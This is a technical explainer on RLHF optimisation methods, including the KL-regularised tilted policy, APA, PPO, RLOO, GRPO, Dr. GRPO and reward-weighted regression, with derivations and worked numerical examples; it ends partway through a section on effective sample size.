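# Advantage-induced policy alignment and other ways to optimise a language model against a learned reward

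## Reward, drift and the policy that balances them

Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly while keeping it close to the model it started as. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) as a replacement for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then one of the most widely used algorithms for this task. Other methods for the same problem include direct preference optimisation (DPO), several kinds of weighted imitation and some newer squared-error methods. Most of them start from the same formula for the model that training should produce.

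Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A developer collects comparisons between pairs of a language model's responses and fits a second network to them so that it can score any response. The developer then trains the language model to score higher. The score only approximates human judgement, and if training pushes the model far enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call that stage over-optimisation, and it is one reason to pair the reward with a limit on how far training can move the model.

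A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and these probabilities determine the probability of every whole response. Viewed this way, the model is a *policy*. The *base policy* is the model before training on the reward begins. The *reference policy* is the one from which a method measures *drift*, or how far the trained policy has moved. The base and reference policies are usually the same model.

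### From comparisons to a score

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training data are comparisons: two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person, or another AI model, preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, set out the usual recipe. It links scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

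P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response's predicted chance is 73% if it leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3.

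The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs the score. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude equal to the model's probability for the wrong outcome. This is 0.12 if the winner leads by 2 and 0.88 if it trails by 2. Minimising the loss over the whole dataset is maximum-likelihood estimation of the scores.

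The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a score has no natural zero. Developers often shift the scores to average zero for convenience, which doesn't change which policy is best.

A single number has limits as a measure of human preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies Bradley–Terry with the binary logit model that economists use for choices between two options. It also points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, because the fitted score depends on who supplied the labels and how the loss combined them. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's post-training course notes that the theorem justifying a single utility function needs preferences to obey a few axioms, but people's preferences drift, depend on framing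 and are sometimes circular. Labellers also disagree a good deal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. The *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises, is therefore distinct from the *true reward*, the quality that score stands for.

### One choice, or a chain of them

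Theorists describe how a policy produces a response in two ways, both defined in *CPGD* (2025). At the response level, the policy sees the prompt and draws a whole response as a single choice. At the token level, it chooses one token at a time, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Both descriptions give a response the same probability, which is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities.

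They fit the reward less well. The reward model scores finished responses, so in the token-level description the whole reward is assigned to the last token. Training then uses the *advantage* to work out how to credit individual tokens.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A begins with "No", while B and C begin with "Yes" and differ at the next token. The base policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

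The *value* of a situation is the reward that the policy earns on average from there. At the start it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. After "Yes" the policy goes on to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2, so the value there is 1.4. The advantage of a token is the average reward after choosing it, minus the value of the situation in which the policy chose it. "Yes" has an advantage of 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and "No" has −0.7. One step later, the token that leads to C has an advantage of 1.6 and the token that leads to B has −0.4. The advantages in any situation average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage of a whole response is its reward minus the average reward for the prompt, which for C is 3 − 0.7 = 2.3.

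A real language model has too many possible continuations to list, so many methods train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the expected reward from each point in the text, and compute advantages from its predictions.

### Putting a price on drift

The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y

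The logarithm inside is the *log-ratio* of the two policies for one response. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over samples from the policy named first, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the policies match and positive otherwise. A policy that always answered C would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats from the base policy, while one that always answered A would have only 0.69 nats, because A was already common. Log-ratios add up over tokens because log-probabilities do, so many small changes can give a long response a large log-ratio.

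The order of the two policies in this formula matters because the average is taken over the trained policy's samples. The formula therefore penalises the trained policy for producing text that is unlikely under the reference policy. Responses that the trained policy no longer gives add nothing to the sum.

The objective is then expected reward minus priced drift:

J(π) = (average of r(y) over samples from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

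The *KL coefficient* β is the number of points of reward subtracted for each nat of drift. Its effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten without changing β makes the penalty ten times smaller relative to the reward. Zhu and colleagues write λ for this coefficient.

There are two reasons to penalise drift. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, which protects against a faulty score. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even if the score were faultless. If only reward counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, because giving any to a lower-scoring response reduces the expected reward. They point to the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen in translation, dialogue and code generation. They grant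 that there is a case for giving a user who wants a summary only the best one, but reply that a policy which keeps its full spread of responses can also indicate how uncertain it is.

In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty for drift from a reference policy. Many such recipes take their reward from a program that checks the answer, and he considers these rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than those from reward models.

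### Deriving the tilted policy

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only algebra. Fix one prompt and write both terms of J as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × ( r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) )

Take −β outside the sum. The reward inside becomes r(y)/β, which equals log exp(r(y)/β), so it can join the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

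This looks like a KL divergence from π to the quantity π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). That quantity is not yet a policy, because its values over all responses do not sum to one. Call their sum Z, the *normaliser*:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z gives a proper probability distribution, the *tilted policy*:

π_tilt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) in the objective by Z × π_tilt(y). The factor Z comes out of the logarithm as a constant:

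J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

Z depends on the prompt, the reward, β and the reference policy, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the maximum of J is β log Z, and only the tilted policy reaches it. Any other policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. The evidence can raise or lower a response's probability, but a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero. The formula also confirms the earlier remark that scores have no fixed zero point. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies each numerator and Z by the same factor, exp(c/β).

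Taking logarithms turns the formula into one equation per response:

β log(π_tilt(y) / π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

This equation has only policy probabilities on the left, and only the reward and a constant for each prompt on the right. Several training losses are designed to make it hold.

### The three responses again

The table shows the full calculation for responses A, B and C, with the base policy as reference. "Weight" means base probability times exp(r/β), and the weights in each column add up to Z.

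| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | Weight, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.30 | 2.96 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.56 | 40.34 | 0.92 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 3.60 | 1.00 | 43.80 | 1.00 |

At β = 1 the mean reward rises from the base policy's 0.7 to 1.98. The drift is the sum of each tilted probability times its log-ratio. A contributes −0.18, B −0.08 and C 0.96, for a total of 0.70 nats. The objective is therefore 1.98 − 0.70 = 1.28, which equals log 3.60, as the derivation requires. The two extremes, keeping the base policy and always answering C, both score lower, at 0.70 to two decimals. Always answering C earns a reward of 3 but has a drift penalty of 2.30.

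Halving β raises the mean reward to 2.83 and the drift to 1.88 nats. The first 0.70 nats of drift added 1.28 points of reward, while the next 1.18 nats added only 0.85. At any setting of β, a small further increase in drift raises the mean reward by β points per nat.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that lowering β traces the most reward obtainable at each level of drift (its own β is the inverse of the one here, so larger values mean more tilt). Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and drift must end up close to the tilted policy in KL divergence. The tilted policy is therefore a fair benchmark even for methods that don't use it explicitly.

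### Why nobody can compute the normaliser

Adding three weights is easy, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and computing Z requires the probability and reward of every one. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) concludes that nobody can therefore sample from the tilted policy directly. One can only approximate it, using samples from the base policy and their scores.

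We can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference policy, but rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average. In the example at β = 0.5, C accounts for 92% of Z but has only a 10% chance of appearing in each sample. Ten samples miss it about 35% of the time, and the estimate then falls between 1 and 7.4, while the true value is 43.8. With a real model, the responses that contribute most to Z can be far rarer than C.

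Z cancels in the ratio of two tilted probabilities. At β = 1, for example, C is about 1.85 times as likely as B (0.56 against 0.30), which is the base ratio of 1/4 multiplied by exp(3 − 1). DPO relies on this cancellation. Methods that work on one response at a time have to estimate log Z, learn it or assume a value for it.

### Tilting one token at a time

APA applies the same formula to each next token, replacing response probabilities with the reference policy's token probabilities and the reward with the token's advantage. The normaliser now sums over the vocabulary, which is a manageable number of terms, but each term requires an advantage estimate.

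The result is a slightly different target. In the example at β = 1, tilting the first token by its advantage under the base policy gives "No" a probability of 0.20 and "Yes" 0.80. Tilting the second token gives B 0.35 and C 0.65 after "Yes". The overall probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.20, 0.28 and 0.52, compared with 0.14, 0.30 and 0.56 for the response-level tilt. They differ because the value after "Yes", 1.4, is calculated as if the base policy will choose the second token. A policy that also favours C at that step would earn a higher average reward after "Yes".

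Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, express the token-level optimum using "soft" values, which account for the tilting of later tokens. With the KL penalty included, the soft value after "Yes" is log(0.8 × exp(1) + 0.2 × exp(3)) = 1.82. Using 1.82 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" restores A's probability to exactly 0.14. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states more generally that token-level targets built from ordinary advantages multiply to give the response-level target only when the accumulated token normalisers are the same for every response.

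### By what loss, and on whose samples

The reward model, the reference policy and the value of β determine the target policy. Training a network to match that target is a separate problem. Korbak and colleagues stress this separation because it distinguishes two failures. The target may misrepresent what people want, or the trained network may end up far from the target. A better optimiser helps only with the second failure, and if the reward model is wrong, bringing the network closer to the target can make its responses worse.

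The methods differ in the loss they use to move the network towards the tilted policy and in which model's samples they train on. The policy that generated the training responses is the *sampler*. Training is *on-policy* when the sampler is the current policy and *off-policy* when it is an older checkpoint or some other model. Training on a fixed dataset of comparisons is off-policy from the first update onwards. Large runs tend to become off-policy even when nobody wants them to. Zhang describes systems in which workers keep generating text with an old checkpoint while the learner updates, and the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights.

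The samples also affect what a loss measures. Maximising J on the policy's own samples minimises KL(π ‖ π_tilt), which penalises the policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the target. Imitating samples from the target, or samples reweighted to resemble it, minimises KL(π_tilt ‖ π), which penalises the policy for leaving out responses that are likely under the target. Maximising J is usually said to concentrate the policy on a few high-reward responses, and imitation to spread it across all of them, though Lambert cautions that this intuition assumes a policy with a single peak, which language models do not have. A squared-error loss penalises the squared difference between the two sides of the log-ratio equation, on whatever responses the sampler supplied.

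If the network could represent the tilted policy exactly and the samples covered every response, minimising the exact version of any of these losses would produce the same policy. Real networks cannot represent the tilted policy exactly and train on only a few responses per prompt, so the losses can produce different policies.

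## Training with PPO and its critic-free variants

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches the tilted policy by trial and error. It samples responses from the current policy, makes the better ones more likely, and repeats. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained their reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text. Each PPO run used about two million responses, in batches of 512 or 1,024.

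### Sampling, scoring and charging for drift

The current policy generates a response to each prompt in the batch, and the reward model scores it. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to mean zero and variance one on the base policy's responses, which kept the reward scale steady when they retrained the reward model.

PPO then subtracts the KL penalty from the reward itself, token by token. Each token costs β times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the score:

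r_t = −β log(π(token) / π_ref(token)), plus the response's score if t is the last token

Response C from the previous section begins with "Yes" and scores 3. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, and that of the next token, which leads to C, from 0.2 to 0.5. At β = 1, the penalty is log 1.6 = 0.47 for "Yes" and log 2.5 = 0.92 for the next token, so the response's total reward falls from 3 to 1.61. The objective J is the average of this total over the policy's own responses.

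### Estimating advantages with a critic

PPO turns the critic's predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction just before token t, and V is zero once the response has ended. So δ_t is the reward for the token plus the change in the prediction from before the token to after it. The general formula also discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is commonly set to 1 when training language models.

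The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimates rely on the critic. Suppose the base policy produces response C and there is no KL penalty. An exact critic predicts 0.7 at the start and 1.4 after "Yes", so the two δ values are 0.7 and 1.6. With λ = 0, these are the advantage estimates, and they match the true advantages. With λ = 1, the estimate for "Yes" is 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, because it includes the effect of randomly drawing C at the next step. The average over many samples is still 0.7, but any single estimate is noisy.

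Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.4 after "Yes". With λ = 0, the estimate for "Yes" is −0.3, so training lowers the probability of a good token no matter how many samples it uses. With λ = 1, the estimate is still 2.3 because the faulty prediction cancels out. A low λ therefore reduces noise but makes the gradient more sensitive to the critic's errors.

For language models, the noise seems to be the smaller problem. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and it reached a higher reward with each increase. They attribute this to starting from an already trained model. After the first token of a response, their model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16, so its samples vary much less than those of a randomly initialised robot controller.

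The critic trains alongside the policy, with a squared-error loss between its predictions and the returns.

### Taking several steps on one batch

Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes. After one step the policy no longer matches the sampler, so PPO multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio, ρ = π(token) / π_old(token), where π_old is the sampler. It also limits the benefit of moving that ratio far from 1. The quantity to maximise, averaged over tokens, is

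min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The table uses ε = 0.2, the value that did best in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests.

| Advantage | Ratio | ρ Â | Clipped version | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
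| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the probability |

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good token's probability more than 20% above the sampler's, or to lower a bad token's more than 20% below it. If the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good token rarer or a bad one more common, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still corrects the mistake.

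Clipping does not reverse an update that moves a token's probability too far in the right direction. On the first step every ratio is 1, so no token reaches the clipping limit. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that if this first gradient is large, one step can move the policy far from the sampler. Suppose that step raises the probability of a token with advantage +2 from 0.10 to 0.50. The ratio is then 5, but the objective for this token is flat at 2.4 for every ratio above 1.2, so the objective is the same at 0.50 as at 0.12. Later steps on the batch may raise the probability further, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

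The KL penalty doesn't limit how far the policy moves within a batch either, because PPO computes it only once, when it scores the responses. The penalty reflects the policy's changes only from the next batch, and it pulls the policy towards the reference policy rather than the policy that sampled the responses.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual range, although 19% of all the probability has gone to other tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, so the clip blocks any further rise, although hardly any probability has moved. When they lifted the clip for tokens that the sampler gave a probability below 0.1, training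 on maths problems became substantially faster. Their method, DPPO, replaces the ratio test with an estimate of how much the whole next-token distribution has changed. The simplest version bases this estimate on the change in the sampled token's probability.

A run seems to need the clip more the further its policy moves from the one that generated its samples. In the original robotics tests, where 0 was a random policy's score and 1 the best result, PPO scored 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues, who took two gradient steps per batch from a pretrained model, found that the clip affected under 5% of the loss on average and that removing it slightly improved the reward. On a maths task, however, Qi and colleagues saw runs without any such limit collapse even at very low learning rates, as the probabilities computed by the generating and training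 software diverged. A run that takes one or two steps on fresh samples can probably do without the clip, as long as those two sets of probabilities agree.

### Adjusting the KL coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they fixed a target drift instead and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

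e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

With a target of 8 nats and a measured drift of 8.8, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can in one batch. Doubling β takes 35 such batches. The controller can correct a slow trend over a run of several thousand batches, but it reacts too slowly to stop a sudden jump. It also changes the goal of training, because every new β defines a different tilted policy.

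The original PPO paper also tests an adaptive penalty on the policy's distance from the sampler. The penalty's coefficient doubles when that distance is too far above a target and halves when it is too far below. This did worse than clipping in the robotics tests, with scores between 0.68 and 0.74.

### RLOO: other responses as the baseline

PPO keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is also hard to train, because it must be accurate at every token but only the last token receives a score. Several variants drop the critic and compare each response with others to the same prompt.

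REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues took from earlier work and applied to RLHF, does this most directly. It samples k responses to a prompt, subtracts the KL penalty from each score to get R, and sets

Â_i = R_i − (average R of the other k − 1 responses)

The whole response counts as one choice, so all its tokens share this advantage. The update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability, without PPO's probability ratio or clipping. Lambert explains that leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that response. With k = 2, the update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*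 (2025) describes a close relative, ReMax, whose baseline is the reward of one extra response generated by always choosing the most likely token.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods using learned rewards on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant. GPT-4 judged each method's responses against reference responses from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

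| Method | Learned critic | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Assistant, Pythia 6.9B | Assistant, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1, no clip | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Setting λ to 1 and removing the clip, while keeping a learned baseline (second row), accounts for 20 of the 32 points that RLOO gains over PPO on the Llama model. Dropping the critic added only 3 points. The rest came from comparing several responses per prompt, which also requires generating more text.

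The PPO baseline may have been weak. Its responses on the assistant task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and answers that short would probably be judged less helpful whatever the algorithm's merits. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not study over-optimisation, so their experiments don't show how the methods compare once higher reward no longer means better responses.

### GRPO: dividing by the spread

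Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, also samples a group of responses per prompt, but it rescales their rewards:

Â_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Unlike RLOO, GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so it can take several gradient steps per batch. It averages the loss over the tokens of each response and puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

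Dividing by the standard deviation means that the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. Two responses that score 1.00 and 1.02 get advantages of −1 and +1, as they would if they scored 0 and 10. Multiplying GRPO's objective for one prompt by the standard deviation of its rewards gives the ordinary advantage minus a drift penalty with coefficient β × standard deviation. At β = 0.04, the penalty for a nat of drift is equivalent to 0.08 points of reward on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.004 points where it is 0.1. Relative to the reward, the penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the reward model gives the responses similar scores, and on those prompts the model's errors are likely to account for more of the difference between scores.

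GRPO worked with a learned reward in its first test. Training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a reward model raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These answers can be checked, so the gain was in true reward and not just in the proxy. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version that periodically retrains the reward model on the new policy's responses and makes the current policy the new reference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to help train a general-purpose model.

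### Dr. GRPO: removing two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's divisions distort training. One of these divides by response length, so a bad response with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000. Because this penalises each token less in longer responses, training favours long bad responses over short ones, while among good responses it favours short ones.

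Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same reward. For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the result as maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a small gain on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time.

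Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") removes both divisions. Its advantage is simply the reward minus the group mean. For a group of four responses from the running example, again without the KL penalty, the methods give these advantages:

| Response | Reward | RLOO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| A | 0 | −1.33 | −0.82 | −1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
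| C | 3 | 2.67 | 1.63 | 2.00 |

With four responses per prompt, RLOO's advantages are 4/3 of Dr. GRPO's. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the factor for a group of J responses is J/(J − 1). This factor is the same for every response, so a change in learning rate can compensate for it. The two methods still differ because Dr. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and, in its published form, has no KL penalty.

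Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with a program checking the answers. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO held the length down, made incorrect answers much shorter, and reached similar accuracy with fewer tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO when responses gradually get longer without becoming more accurate.

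The length bias arises in the same way when the reward comes from a reward model. Switching from GRPO to PPO may not avoid it, because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they checked, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists removing the KL penalty as Dr. GRPO's third change from GRPO, but Liu and colleagues justify the removal only for rule-based checkers, which stay accurate however far the policy moves. The usual argument for the penalty still applies to a learned reward model, so a developer who uses Dr. GRPO with one has good reason to restore the penalty.

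### Choosing a variant and its settings

For a learned reward, RLOO has the most direct evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from models of about 7 billion parameters evaluated by an AI judge. It is also the simplest to implement. GRPO or Dr. GRPO makes more sense when a developer needs clipping because they want to take many steps on each batch. A critic is worth adding mainly when different parts of a response deserve different credit, since the group methods give every token the same advantage when each response gets one score. *DeepSeekMath* addresses this with a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning.

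A 2026 comparison suggests that the form of the limit also matters under learned rewards. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B models against a Skywork reward model, using prompts from general preference datasets. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO, and to a higher final level, for both models. A higher proxy reward does not establish that responses are better, but the Qwen3 model trained with DPPO also won about 80% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark with an AI judge. The comparison did not include PPO with a critic.

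Whichever variant they choose, developers must set the number of responses per prompt, the batch size, the number of steps per batch, the learning rate, β and, where the method has one, the clip range. PPO adds λ, the critic's training settings, often a separate clip for the critic's predictions, and the controller's constants if β is adaptive. Zhu and colleagues cite this long list as a reason to prefer APA, which has one main setting and outscored PPO in their tests. Three published runs with learned rewards used these values:

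| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues (PPO) | Ahmadian and colleagues (RLOO) | *DeepSeekMath* (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 2 or 4 | 64 |
| Batch size | 512 or 1,024 | 512 or 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 7 × 10⁻⁶ or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| β | fixed or adaptive | 0.03 for summaries, 0.10 for the assistant | 0.04 |

The β values are not comparable across columns, because each depends on the scale of its rewards and the effect of GRPO's β also varies from prompt to prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step per batch, so its ratios were always 1 and clipping had no effect.

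Some recent recipes omit the KL penalty when a program checks the answers and also change the clip. The GRPO baseline in Qi and colleagues' 2026 experiments uses an uneven clip range for the ratio, from 0.8 to 1.28. The higher upper limit comes from DAPO, a 2025 method, and lets the probability of rare tokens increase more before clipping takes effect.

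## Imitating samples weighted by reward

Another family of methods uses reward to weight the examples in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The developer samples responses, scores them and trains the model to imitate them, giving higher-scoring responses more weight.

The idea comes from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) reduced learning from immediate rewards to a regression in which an action's weight depends on its reward. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) now commonly uses the weight exp(reward/β). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward with the advantage. Several language-model methods build on this method, AWR.

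### Deriving the loss

The derivation looks for the network that is closest to the tilted policy, as measured by KL(π_tilt ‖ π). For one prompt,

KL(π_tilt ‖ π) = Σ π_tilt(y) log π_tilt(y) − Σ π_tilt(y) log π(y)

Training doesn't affect the first sum. Substituting the formula for the tilted policy turns the second term into

−(1/Z) Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)

A sum weighted by π_ref(y) is an average over responses sampled from the reference policy, so nobody has to sample from the tilted policy. AWR drops the factor 1/Z and uses the advantage A in place of the reward:

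L_AWR = −(average of exp(A(y)/β) × log π(y) over sampled responses)

This is the standard fine-tuning loss with one extra factor. In the running example, ten samples that match the base policy include five of response A, four of B and one of C. At β = 1, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the total weights for A, B and C are 5.0, 10.9 and 20.1. These are 14%, 30% and 56% of the sum, which are the tilted policy's probabilities.

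Using advantages instead of raw rewards doesn't change the relative weights of responses to the same prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts. With raw rewards and β = 0.5, a prompt whose responses all score 2 points higher than another prompt's gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight. In robot simulations, Peng and colleagues found that performance fell noticeably when they stopped subtracting the average. On one walking task, their full method earned a return of 5,813, against 2,617 for PPO and 406 for RWR.

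### What happens to variety

Suppose the tilted policy gives A a probability of 0.14, but a network has nearly eliminated A while keeping B and C in proportion. AWR minimises KL(π_tilt ‖ π), which is 0.56 nats if the network gives A a probability of 0.001 and 1.52 nats if it gives A one in a million, and which keeps growing as A gets rarer. Maximising J corresponds to minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_tilt), which never exceeds 0.15 nats however rare A becomes.

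Weighted imitation should therefore preserve more variety when the network can't match the target exactly. But it also preserves mediocre responses such as A. Every weight is positive, so training pushes up the probability of even a bad response slightly, and that response becomes rarer only because training pushes others up more. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), which describes a way to train small models on sampled answers, adds a separate penalty that lowers the probability of tokens in incorrect answers.

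### Keeping only the best of several

A cruder version samples n responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest score. This gives that response a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

With n = 4 in the running example, A is the best sample only if all four are A, which has probability 0.06. C is the best whenever it appears, which has probability 0.34, and B is the best with the remaining probability of 0.59. A network that learned these probabilities would get an average reward of 1.63 with 0.53 nats of drift, while the tilted policy gets 1.80 with the same drift. Best-of-four does worse because it uses only the ranking, so C's lead of 2 points over B has the same effect as a lead of 0.01 would.

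The scale of the rewards doesn't matter, and no weight can grow without bound. One round can raise a response's probability at most n-fold, which limits drift to log n, or 1.39 nats for n = 4.

### How many samples really count

With exponential weights, a few samples can determine most of the update. A standard measure of this is the effective share of samples, which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. It is 100% when all weights are equal and 1/N when one of N samples has all the weight.

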